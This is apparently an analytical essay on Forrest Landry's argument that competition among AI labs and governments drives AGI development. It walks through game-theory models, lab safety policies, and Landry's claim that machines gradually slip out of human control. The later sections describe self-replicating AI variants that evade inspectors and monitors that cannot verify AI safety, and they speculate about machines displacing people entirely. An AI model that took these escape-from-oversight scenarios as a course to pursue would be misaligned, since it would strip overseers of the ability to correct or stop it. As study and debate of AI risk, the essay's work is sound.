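# Forrest Landry on multipolar traps and the competition to build AGI

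## Forrest Landry, his interviews and the idea of a multipolar trap

Forrest Landry is an American philosopher and software designer. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to end all life on Earth, and argues that competition is driving people to build it even though they would all be better off if nobody did. He calls this a multipolar trap, in which several actors each do what is best for themselves and together produce a result that is worse for all of them than if they had cooperated. The idea predates Landry. Game theorists study its simplest form as the prisoner's dilemma, social scientists call the general case a collective action problem, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave it a mythological name, Moloch, in a 2014 essay.

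### Landry and the interviews

Landry came to AI from metaphysics and systems design. He grew up in rural Maine, where he did woodworking with his father. According to the profile *Forrest Landry*, he went on to found Magic Flight, a company known for its portable vaporizer, and to work on large software systems for the FBI, the research agency DARPA and the Library of Congress. In his book *An Immanent Metaphysics*, he tries to give an exact account of what exists and how anyone can know it. He later worked on governance and existential risk with the Consilience Project of Daniel Schmachtenberger, who also often speaks of multipolar traps.

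He set out the argument about AI in two long conversations with the podcaster Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. They recorded the first on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and the second seventeen days later. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181* and *Transcript of EP 183* are rough texts that neither the show nor Landry revised, so a single phrase from them is weak evidence of his views. Landry also made the case in a written dialogue, *No People as Pets*. A lay summary of it, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, states its conclusion that keeping AGI aligned with human interests from outside is strictly impossible over the long term.

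Landry returned to competition in an interview released in June 2023, this time as a problem for the design of whole civilizations. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 189*, he accepts that status games and arms races are real forces, and he recalls spending years trying to prove that the nature of people and technology makes a lasting civilization impossible. When he failed, he tried to prove the opposite, that a solution exists, and says he succeeded. His pessimism about AGI therefore does not extend to cooperation in general.

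Landry sorts AI by the range of situations in which it can respond. A narrow system works in one domain, such as a medical chatbot that answers medical questions or a robot that operates only on a single factory floor. AGI responds across many domains and can do almost any task a human can, perhaps better. His definition leaves out consciousness because he considers it irrelevant to safety. By this standard, he was already willing to call GPT-4 general in a specific sense on the day of its release, because he understood it to combine text, images, audio and video. (The model released that day took only text and images.) Readers who use AGI to mean only a machine that outperforms people at everything will place the dangers he warns about further in the future than he does.

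### From two prisoners to a thousand fish farms

In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both talk, each serves two. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Talking shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both talk, and both serve two years when they could have served one.

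On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry described the multipolar trap as an extension of this game to many actors. If they coordinated, they could all benefit. If any of them defects and does what is best for itself, the whole commons suffers. Because each actor more or less has to reason the same way, they all arrive at what he called a tragedy of the commons, a race to the bottom. Landry uses the two terms together because they involve the same reasoning, though elsewhere their meanings differ slightly. In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin a resource they share, while in a race to the bottom, rivals keep lowering a standard so as not to fall behind, as when governments cut taxes and regulations to lure businesses from each other.

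Alexander (2014) illustrates that reasoning in *Meditations on Moloch* with a numerical example from his older essay against dogmatic libertarianism, which he later reposted as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month when the water is clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, they earn nothing. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. The table is calculated from these figures.

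| Farms without a filter | Profit of a farm with a filter | Profit of a farm without one | Total for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

A farmer who disconnects the filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to the extra dirt, a gain of $299. The other 999 farms lose a dollar each. The gain is the same whether nobody else has disconnected or everybody has, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. As long as fewer than 300 farms have disconnected, a farm without a filter earns more than it did when everyone filtered. Once more than 300 have disconnected, even the defectors earn less than they did then, but a farmer who reconnected alone would lose another $299 a month.

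Seeing this doesn't help them much either. In Alexander's telling, all but one of the farmers sign a pact to use filters. The one who stays out earns $999, and the others start to disconnect their filters again. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* recounts a similar case among real fishing crews, who heard warnings that the northern cod fishery would collapse. The warnings worried them, but no crew wanted to catch less while competitors caught the fish it left.

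Under Landry's definition, one defection is enough to hurt the whole commons, whereas a single polluter on the lake costs each neighbour a dollar, and it takes hundreds of polluters to cause the disaster. For most traps the difference is a matter of degree, but it becomes important when a defector might build a machine that nobody can control.

### Alexander's Moloch

Alexander's essay contains fourteen such cases, including arms races, sweatshops and cancer, from which he draws a general rule. People or firms compete for one thing and discover that they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest must do the same or disappear. Once everyone has done so, nobody is ahead any longer, and they have all lost what they gave up. The process repeats when another opportunity for such a trade arises.

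Alexander's starkest illustration is a colony of rats on a fertile island. While food is plentiful, the rats make art. Once there are as many rats as the island can feed, a sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging loses fewer of its members. After some generations no rat makes art at all, though none of them wanted that. The name Moloch is meant to capture the same lack of intention, since Alexander speaks of the system as a person to show how little it resembles one. He borrowed the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the blog Language Log, traces it to a god of the Hebrew Bible who by tradition demanded child sacrifice.

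Alexander names four restraints that have kept life from sinking to bare subsistence. Resources are sometimes abundant. Bodies have limits, so a slave-owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Firms and politicians have to satisfy customers, workers and voters. And people coordinate, mainly through governments. He expects technology to weaken these restraints. For example, a coffee plantation pays its pickers tolerably because it needs them, but that reason disappears once somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply.

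*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander gets this bleak result by assuming people are entirely selfish, and that making them 95 per cent selfish would be almost enough to let niceness win. The fish farms allow a rough test. Filtering costs a farmer $299 and gives the neighbours $999 between them, so a farmer who valued a neighbour's dollar at 30 cents would keep the filter on. If being 95 per cent selfish means valuing that dollar at five cents, the farmer would turn the filter off, but would keep it on if filters cost $50 or each farm's waste reached ten times as many neighbours. The objection is a good reason not to treat the trap as a law of nature, since whether people escape depends on the size of the private gain compared with the harm, which has to be worked out case by case.

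### The playing field

Landry agrees with Alexander that ordinary incentives can lead to a terrible outcome even when no one involved is terrible, and that technology makes the problem worse. His own contribution is about who bears the damage.

The multipolar trap came up on The Jim Rutt Show when Rutt suggested that AI might be dangerous even without misuse or superintelligence, because it would speed up the traps that businesses and nation states are already caught in. He described this as an acceleration of "Game A", the term used for the present growth-driven order by Game B, a circle of thinkers on social redesign to which he belongs. Landry granted that a multipolar trap was at work, but he saw the risk in its side effects. Nobody worries much about what a football match will do to the turf, he said, but when governments or very large companies compete, they damage the ground they compete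 on. In the case of AI, that ground consists of human relationships, cultures and ecosystems, and he expects the harm to show over a hundred years or so.

The farmers on the lake pollute the water their profits depend on, so each has a reason to want the pact, even if each also has a reason to break it. The players in Landry's image do not depend on their turf in this way. Economists call harm to bystanders an externality. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* treats it as a separate problem from coordination and gives the example of a man who sells his house to a careless wasp farmer. The buyer and seller are both content, but the neighbours get stung. Landry's image combines the two problems, because the players cannot stop competing and would not miss some of what they destroy. An agreement among them would then not be enough, because they might agree on terms that suited them all and still ruined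 the field.

Alexander also considers bystanders. His coffee plantation may stand on the habitat of a rare bird or on another tribe's burial ground, and he expects both to be sacrificed if neither customers nor workers care. These examples come late in a list, whereas Landry treats bystanders as the main victims. The obvious difficulty is that companies and governments consist of people, who live on the field along with everyone else. Landry responds by treating the institution itself as the player, with its own needs, and even describes a business as a component of an AI system rather than the reverse. His argument depends heavily on this step. The football image illustrates it but gives no reason to believe it. What reasons he gives come from his theory of substrate-needs convergence, which holds that selection slowly favours what machines need over what people need.

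### A new name for an old problem?

Some readers doubt that a new term was needed. Second Renaissance's glossary entry *Multipolar trap* describes the trap as seemingly identical to a collective action problem, traces the phrase to Alexander's essay, and says it is unclear why Schmachtenberger prefers it. The entry suggests one possible difference, which is that a multipolar trap involves many parties while the classic prisoner's dilemma involves two. But collective action problems usually involve many parties too, so this does little to distinguish them from multipolar traps.

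The critics are right about the fish farms, which "prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players" describes completely. Schmachtenberger's own definition is narrower. In ServiceSpace's *Multi-polar Traps*, he describes a race in which everyone must pursue whatever wins in the short term, even if this makes the entire system "self-terminate" in the long term. Such a race eliminates those who abstain and eventually wrecks the system that supports it, whereas an ordinary collective action problem, such as a village never getting its bridge or a boycott never attracting enough shoppers, can go on for centuries without destroying anybody. Landry uses the term in much the same way, and a separate name is useful for this narrower class of cases.

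The looser usage blurs the difference between two kinds of game, as shown by an example that Second Renaissance quotes as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Alexander imagines a country where every citizen must take eight hours of electric shocks a day and help to kill anyone who refuses or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone obeys out of fear of everyone else. If the others stopped enforcing the rule, no citizen would have any reason to continue the shocks, so they could all escape once they trusted one another to stop together. This makes their predicament closer to what game theorists call an assurance game. A fish farmer, by contrast, gains $299 by cheating even when all the neighbours are honest, so the farmers need someone to make cheating less profitable. "Multipolar trap" covers both cases, so applying the phrase to AI leaves open which game the developers are playing.

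## Why companies and armies compete to build AGI

When Rutt asked Landry on The Jim Rutt Show why anyone would go beyond narrow AI, Landry answered that some people see general AI as a cure-all, and that this belief and market incentives together drive its development. He compared the belief to the early marketing of the internet as a way to spread democracy, connect lonely people and open libraries to everyone.

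General systems are also useful for planning. Landry talks about advanced planning systems that would help a business leader or a general form a strategy. Strategies have to account for many things happening at once, so planning them takes a more general system than a medical chatbot. Landry calls these planning systems force multipliers, and he expects them to widen the lead of the very rich because only people with a lot of capital can make full use of them. Rutt said that whoever owns an early AGI wants it to be bigger and stronger than a competitor's.

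### Benefits for whom?

Rutt presented the optimistic case by citing the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who describes AGI as the last invention humanity will need to make. AGI could then work out new physics, design proteins and run the economy more rationally. Landry agreed that it could do anything that is possible, but he rejected the idea that it would do these things for people.

Rutt took this to mean that AGI might not share human interests. Landry replied that it is guaranteed not to share them, even those of the people who build it, because he thinks no engineering method can keep such a system under control. He therefore calls the benefits of AGI illusory, though he allows that they may briefly look real. He sees real benefits in narrow AI, such as translation, transcription and better-informed doctors.

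"Illusory" is too strong a word for benefits that last a while. A cure discovered by an early AGI would still have saved patients, even if machines ruined the planet a century later. The claim also adds nothing to Landry's argument that AGI cannot be controlled. If he is right about control, the benefits will not last, and if he is wrong, the competitors are racing for something valuable.

Finally, Landry says the competitors expect to control what they build, which he regards as a delusion. This trap differs from the one on the lake, where a fish farmer who disconnects the filter really does gain $299. A company that builds AGI gains nothing lasting but thinks it will. In principle, changing the companies' minds could therefore stop the race, but it would never work on the farmers.

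In notes that a collaborator posted online, Landry explains why he expects persuasion to fail. Nobody has seen AGI at work, so it is easy to hype, and marketing sways investors more than truth does when they think they might get back 10,000 times their money. People are mostly out for themselves and want to be on the winning side. They reason selectively, so they find arguments that building AGI is mostly harmless, or that the best course is to keep building it while doing more safety work. They are so attracted to the possibility of a well-behaved AGI that they dismiss any suggestion that it is impossible without examining it.

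One reader replied that Landry had misdiagnosed the developers, because nobody can call an action irrational without knowing its goal, and people who want faster progress may have different goals from Landry's, perhaps more selfish ones. The reader also put the chance of solving the control problem within twenty or thirty years at 60 per cent, but later admitted to having no good arguments for such optimism. The point about goals doesn't depend on that estimate. Landry's notes describe how people could come to believe that AGI can be controlled whether or not it's true, so they cannot show that the belief is false. They also don't distinguish ignorance from self-interest. Better information might change the mind of an executive who misjudges the danger, but not of one who understands it and wants the money anyway.

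### The military case

Rutt made the military case, and Landry said he agreed with all of it. Rutt pointed out that many of the great jumps in technology came in wartime, and he saw an AI arms race developing between China and its rivals. He said the war in Ukraine showed how much precision matters, since fifteen guided rockets can do more damage than a mass of crude artillery. In March 2023, he thought neither side in that war had yet deployed machines that could fight on their own for long periods, but he expected autonomous tanks to be feasible within ten years. He argued that a tank is easier to automate than a car because its makers care much less about whom it runs over. He also argued that even if civilian companies backed away from AI, the threat of war alone would force governments to keep developing it.

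Rutt noted that an autonomous tank is nowhere near an AGI, so his examples show a race for narrow military AI. The step to AGI depends on something like Landry's planning systems, which would give a general help with strategy as well as a weapon. But the military race fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the commercial one does, because more accurate rockets win battles until the enemy has them too. Telling generals that the benefits are an illusion therefore could not end this race.

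### A game with two labs

Whether competitors could stop depends partly on how dangerous they think AGI is. Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to build it. A lab that builds alone gains 10, and the lab it leaves behind loses 5. If both build, neither gets ahead. If either builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each lab loses 100. These numbers are made up to illustrate how the game changes as the risk rises.

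| Result for a lab | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 8 | 0 | −90 |
| The other lab leaves it behind | −7 | −15 | −105 |
| Both labs build | −2 | −10 | −100 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent, then whatever the other lab does, each lab does better by building. It gets 8 instead of 0 if the other refrains, and −2 instead of −7 if the other builds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both labs build and end up with −2 when they could have had 0 by refraining. At 100 per cent, building is still slightly better for a lab whose rival builds, but a lab that builds alone loses 90. Each lab therefore prefers to refrain if it trusts the other to do the same, which makes this an assurance game. The game changes from one type to the other at 10 per cent, where the expected loss from a catastrophe equals the prize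 for building alone.

Two features of the game make building look better than it may be. The game counts the penalty for being left behind even after a catastrophe, when being behind would hardly matter. If the prize and the penalty counted only when no catastrophe happened, the switch would come at about 9 per cent, and a lab that was certain of catastrophe would gain nothing by joining a race. The game also assumes that a second builder adds no risk. If a second builder added more than five percentage points, a lab would do better to stay out even while its rival was building.

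On these numbers, even people who doubt Landry's conclusion are caught in the trap. In the first interview, Rutt read out some estimates of the risk from AI that Scott Alexander had collected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put it at 2 per cent, the philosopher William MacAskill at 3, the median machine-learning researcher at 5 to 10, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, at 90 or more. Only Yudkowsky's figure is clearly on the assurance side. Landry suggested a risk above 99.99 per cent over the next thousand years and said the others had left out the slow process that worries him most.

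Those estimates date from March 2023 and came from a handful of people. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. The field is therefore split over whether the risk reaches about the level at which the two-lab game switches. That level depends on the payoffs. A lab that considered catastrophe fifty times as bad as winning is good, rather than ten times, would switch at 2 per cent.

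People who accept Landry's conclusion may still stay in the trap and leave the problem to later generations, because he expects the harm to come slowly. He spoke of two or three generations in the first interview, and of hundreds of years when he returned to The Jim Rutt Show. Businesses usually give distant harm less weight than immediate harm. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, certain catastrophe in sixty years weighs less than a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe today, so the labs are back in a prisoner's dilemma. At 8 per cent, thirty years is enough. In the scenario that Rutt associates with Yudkowsky, a machine could kill everyone in an afternoon, so executives who believed in it would have every reason to want a pact.

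### Could the competitors agree to stop?

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments already have enough reason to hold back from building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Those who want the United States to race for it assume that the first country to get it will be able to overpower all the others, and that governments act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but conclude that the United States should not race. A rival that expected to lose might bomb the data centres before the project was finished. If the builders lost control of a machine stronger than any army, it could overpower their own country. And if they kept control, a few people would hold more power than a democracy could check. Each government would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and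 would build it only for fear that another would. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game.

Their result assumes that governments care about survival and place no value on winning for its own sake. In the two-lab game, this means cutting the prize from 10 to zero, after which any risk of catastrophe produces an assurance game. Companies want the prize, so the argument applies better to governments than to labs. It also assumes a sudden leap in power, since a gradual gain would give rivals time to catch up. Landry is mainly worried about gradual change, in which racing might never look suicidal to a government.

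Trust can fail even between governments that would both rather stop. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

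They respond that inspections need not be perfect, because the more dangerous a race is, the less sure a state has to be that its rival is holding back. In the two-lab game, for example, if the risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent, a lab should refrain only if it is at least 71 per cent sure that the other will too. At 20 per cent, it needs to be only one-third sure. Inspectors could also look for the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project would need, though Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make such a project easier to hide. They are much less hopeful about controlling military AI in general, because it looks so much like civilian AI. Rutt's race for autonomous tanks could therefore continue even if a treaty on superintelligence succeeded.

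Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a more detailed model of two states, in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. When two evenly matched states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, and there is little doubt that superintelligence can be built, a joint pause is stable in the model once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is more than roughly nine times as bad, each state should pause even if the other races. When one state is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the one behind races to catch up. But a state that pauses in this model can still reach superintelligence safely later, which Landry considers impossible. The model therefore supports waiting until the technology is safe, whereas Landry argues that it should never be built.

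Other researchers also find that the type of game can change. Roussel and colleagues credit *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, with combining both views of the race in one model, though its title keeps the older name. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

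Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what exactly makes coordination difficult. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies and all say that AI poses a huge risk. She asks whether the four of them, if they decided to pause, would really be unable to win over the other people they needed or work out how to police the agreement. She adds that they could presumably also contact the leader of China.

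If the four men mean what they say, these questions are hard to dismiss, though they do not prove that an agreement would be easy. The men would be in an assurance game with few enough players to meet in one room. A conversation might still achieve nothing if they privately thought the risk was 2 per cent, or if investors would replace any chief executive who stopped. The second possibility is closer to Landry's view, since he treats the institution as the player, not the person in charge of it.

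### Evidence from the companies

Two leading AI companies have safety policies that take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its plan for handling severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the situation has changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. The next day, Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

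The clause shows that OpenAI expected rivalry to put pressure on its standards, but not that it has ever lowered them because of it. It may have wanted to avoid a rule that would restrict it without making anyone safer. But the promise about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Once one company has released a dangerous system, a second may add little to the danger, just as one more polluter hardly changes a lake that hundreds of farms have already polluted. Every company could then lower its standards and still pass the test.

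In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem" in which the least careful companies would set the pace if a careful one stopped while others continued. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

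This is better evidence for Landry, because a company that presents itself as unusually careful gave up a promise and cited competition as the reason. But Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. It was responding to what it expected its rivals to do, like a farmer who leaves the pact before anyone else has broken it.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the change, saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as an honest admission that the company had made a commitment it was not ready to keep. Anthropic also earns money by releasing models, and it is more respectable to cite rivalry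 than revenue as a reason to continue.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, and it will then wait until its own precautions match theirs. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would continue however careful the others were, so the second promise belongs to an assurance game. But that promise requires little of Anthropic unless it can get the evidence about every relevant competitor. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors when it revised the policy in July 2026.

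Competition has also pushed standards up. Anthropic says it hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. GovAI counts eleven other companies with such frameworks. Anthropic says the safeguards it has introduced so far came at a reasonable cost, but it doubts that this will remain true as models become more capable. Higher costs may matter here as they do on the fish farms, where a farmer who would willingly run a $50 filter may still disconnect one that costs $300.

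## How competition gradually removes people from control

If companies and armies build AI that can do most human work, Landry expects them to keep competing. He argues that this competition will push people out of one task after another until nobody can stop the machines, even if the machines have no goal of displacing people. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry said that even machines a tenth as intelligent as people could displace them.

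### The ratchet

Rutt suggested that people could use the machines but never let them automate their own design or supply chains, and so keep the ability to turn them off. Landry answered that this would work for a time, because people would be acting as a barrier. Useful machines change the world around them, and some of those changes make it easier to build more machines of the same kind. As long as people decide what to build next, they can stop those changes from feeding back into the design.

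But Landry expects this barrier to leak, since everything fails eventually. Engineers will replace parts that corrode with parts that last longer. A company might let software approve a step that an employee used to check. Each leak makes the machines slightly more durable or more numerous, and a company that reversed it would lose ground to rivals that didn't. People would plug some leaks, but others would open, so the machines' gains would add up. Landry calls this a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

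Landry thinks this process is already under way. He supposed that OpenAI's engineers had automated a bit more of their own work with each version of GPT, so that each model took less human effort to build than it otherwise would have. He also pointed to chipmakers, who keep people out of clean rooms as far as they can because dust and moisture ruin the chips, and who run much of the machinery remotely. The chipmaking example is weaker, because a technician who runs a machine from the next room is still doing the job, whereas automating the design of a model can take decisions away from people.

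### What the machines need

The ratchet leads to what Landry calls substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical material of the machines. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, by Landry's collaborator Remmelt Ellen, contrasts this with instrumental convergence, the claim that an agent with almost any goal will seek power, resources and its own survival as means to that goal. Substrate-needs convergence requires only that the machines have parts that wear out, whether or not they pursue goals.

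Machines that maintain themselves have to make replacement parts, which requires mines, chemical plants and factories. Some parts affect their surroundings in ways that help to produce more parts like them, and these become more common, whatever their designers intended. Over time, the machines reshape the world to suit the making and running of hardware. Ellen gives the example of temperature, where chipmakers melt silicon at more than 1,400°C and chips compute best when they are very cold, but people need something close to room temperature all their lives. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the process would wipe out ecosystems in less than 500 years.

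Rutt couldn't see why software without desires would try to survive or grow. Landry replied that the first cell had no such desire either. Rutt then supplied the missing step by pointing out that many early cells probably couldn't reproduce and are no longer here. He imagined 10,000 early AGIs in 2050. Most have no tendency to expand, but a few do expand and dominate by 2100. Landry agreed that this was his argument.

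Made-up growth rates can illustrate the process. Suppose ten of the 10,000 systems multiply and the rest just stay in service. If their number grows by 20 per cent a year, the ten and their copies make up 90 per cent of all systems by 2100. At 10 per cent a year, they make up about a tenth by 2100 and 93 per cent by 2150. Slower growth delays this result but doesn't prevent it, which is why Landry calls the process inexorable.

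The calculation leaves out anyone trying to stop the expanding systems. If inspectors shut down a sixth of them every year, that would cancel out growth of 20 per cent. The barrier therefore doesn't have to be perfect, contrary to Landry's assumption, as long as people remove the leaks as fast as they spread. Ellen makes the good counterargument that error correction removes the variants it can detect and leaves the others to multiply, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. If one of the ten systems escaped every inspection, the inspectors would have gained only about thirteen years. But a large population of machines is hard to hide because it needs power, chips and buildings, so the inspectors' bigger problem may be that the expanding systems make money.

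### The company without people

The economy currently gives people some protection. Ellen points out that a chip factory depends on workers, builders and miners, and could not keep running if it harmed too many of them. The factories that last are therefore ones that people can live with. Landry expects this protection to disappear through economic decoupling, in which the machine economy stops depending on human labour, thought and demand.

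His notes illustrate this with a company that first automates customer service, because it is expensive and nobody likes dealing with abusive customers. The engineers then automate marketing and sales, and later their own jobs. The company's venture capitalists notice that its executives have nobody left to manage, so they dismiss the executives too and start creating companies that run without people. Eventually they stop assessing business plans, because their AI finds the most profitable ones. A few trillionaires may still have economic influence, but the share of the world economy that serves everyone else keeps shrinking.

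Landry doesn't think the owners are safe either. On the show he imagined an Elon Musk III who rules the United States and is afraid to teach his son, Elon Musk IV, how the machinery works, in case the son overthrows him. In this scenario, even the elite lose their place after enough generations.

This last step is the least convincing. An owner who has automated every job in a company can still close it, and shareholders already own many companies that they couldn't run. Rulers have often feared their heirs without letting all knowledge of government die out. Owners would lose control only if they became unable to tell what their machines were doing, or unwilling to shut down machines that made them rich. The second is easier to imagine. It is also unclear who would buy the products once most people had no income. Landry answers that human demand for technology comes first, and that machines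 later create their own demand for mines, chips and more machines.

Rutt offered a happier version in the second interview on The Jim Rutt Show. If machines did all the necessary work, people could sing, dance and play the banjo, an idea known as fully automated luxury communism. Landry replied that the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed the machines replacing them, had also been promised more leisure, but the profits went to the factory owners. Rutt answered that society could own the machines, and that AI might now be good enough to plan an economy, which twentieth-century communists had failed to do. Landry asked how anyone would know that the planning system still served the public rather than itself or whoever controlled it.

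The Luddites' experience is good evidence that owners don't automatically share the gains from automation, but it is poor evidence for decoupling. The mills still needed workers and customers, and the Luddites' descendants eventually earned much more than they had. Landry's case depends on AI replacing mental as well as physical work, which would leave displaced workers with much less to sell.

### How much of the work does competition do?

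Rutt understood Landry to be describing a "socio human political ratchet" driven by business rivalry and war. He pointed out that a GPT-style network isn't going to decide to make itself smarter. Landry agreed that people start the process and that their rivalry speeds it up, but said it doesn't have to keep depending on them. He argued that selection works on anything that varies and copies itself, so the process would still happen without human pressure, but more slowly.

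If a single owner controlled all the world's AI, there would still be some selection, because the owner would replace worn parts with better ones. But an owner who disliked the results could undo them without losing anything to a rival, so the changes would not keep accumulating. Landry said in the first interview that the leaks accumulate because of the multipolar trap. His account therefore seems to require human competition until machines can build and repair each other without help. From then on, the machines might compete among themselves for energy and materials, and a treaty between people would no longer end the competition. This is one reason he would rather people never built AGI.

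### Five conditions and a theorem

Landry also argues that no engineering method could stop this loss of control. To control an AI system, people or a program acting for them would have to know its inputs, model its inner workings, predict its outputs, judge whether those outputs are safe, and block them if they are not. He says all five conditions are necessary and that nobody can meet any of them well enough. One of his reasons is Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property that some programs have and others lack. Landry treats safety as such a property. He concludes that no program can determine, for every AI, whether it is safe, and so machines cannot take over the supervision that people give up.

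The theorem applies only to a checker that has to judge every possible program. Suppose someone adds an instruction to the end of a harmless program that makes it do something dangerous. The new program is dangerous only if the old one finishes. A perfect checker would therefore also determine whether any harmless program finishes, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. But engineers can write programs that are simple enough to check, such as one that repeats a harmless step ten times and stops, and reject any they can't check.

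Newer work also describes both limits on AI safety and ways to work within them. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that any fixed verifier that never certifies an unsafe system will fail to certify some safe systems once they are complex enough. Hasan therefore recommends systems that come with their own proofs of correctness. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of two papers for the AAAI 2026 conference, describes limits that make alignment hard even in the best case. It also examines which safety goals are still achievable and offers formal guarantees for corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

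Landry goes further than the theorem when he says that, in general, nobody can establish whether an AI will be even 10 per cent aligned over ten minutes. Running a program in isolation for a fixed number of steps shows what it does in those steps on a given input. In practice, though, the real world supplies far too many inputs to try.

Rutt made a similar objection. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will survive every earthquake or wind, he said, but engineers can reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use. Landry replied that engineers have equations that predict how a bridge will behave, but that nothing comparable exists for AI. Rutt proposed sending a language model a million test questions and studying the statistics. Landry agreed that this would help, but pointed out that people publish what models write, and developers then train new models on it. Because of this feedback,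 past tests may not cover the situations that matter.

This is a reasonable warning about testing, but it isn't a theorem, because it depends on how little engineers understood in 2023, and they could learn more. Landry's argument would be stronger if he relied on competition here. Large models are hard to check because developers train them instead of writing them line by line. If checkable systems cost more or do less, companies have the same reason to avoid them that the fish farmers have for disconnecting their filters.

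### Could people still stop it?

Landry calls the outcome a certainty, so one realistic way of preventing it would prove him wrong. Rutt imagined founding a religion in 2035 that taught people to fear electrons and turn off all the electricity. Landry admitted that this would work in the short term, but he worries that the change would be too slow for anyone to notice. Switching off the power would also become harder each year, as hospitals, farms and armies came to depend on the machines.

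Rutt's more practical proposal was to limit energy use to 4,000 watts per person, about the level he gave for Portugal. He was responding to Landry's warning that if energy use kept growing as it has for a thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the sun's within 400 years. (That would take growth of more than 5 per cent a year, far above the average for those thousand years.) Rutt replied that such growth will stop because it has to. He also doubted that computing would cover much of the planet, guessing that the world's chip factories would fit into less than 100 square miles and its data centres into about 1,000, and said farming had done far more damage. Landry answered that pollution spreads well beyond the factories that cause it.

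The cap would still let total consumption rise by about two-thirds, since people now use roughly 2,400 watts each on average. It would rule out runaway growth, but the machines could still take a growing share of a fixed supply. Landry didn't dispute that a cap could work, but he said people would first need to become capable of making such a choice together. That seems to conflict with his claim that the outcome is certain.

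In an online discussion of Landry's argument, one reader asked why there are still cows in India. People would benefit from eating them, yet the Hindu majority has protected them for many centuries, so the reader suggested that a civilization of intelligent machines might be able to restrain itself too. Ellen replied that people need almost the same environment as cows but not as machines, that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms, and that some Indians do slaughter or export cows. Ellen said restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because a few unrestrained machines could multiply until they killed everyone.

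At first sight, the point about time works against Ellen, since Hindus have protected cows for much longer than the 500 years Landry gives the machines. It is stronger if we count generations instead of years, because machines that replaced their parts every month would go through 6,000 generations in 500 years, compared with about 160 human generations in 4,000 years. The point about exceptions assumes that the other machines would let the rule-breakers multiply, but they might be much better than human inspectors at finding rule-breakers.

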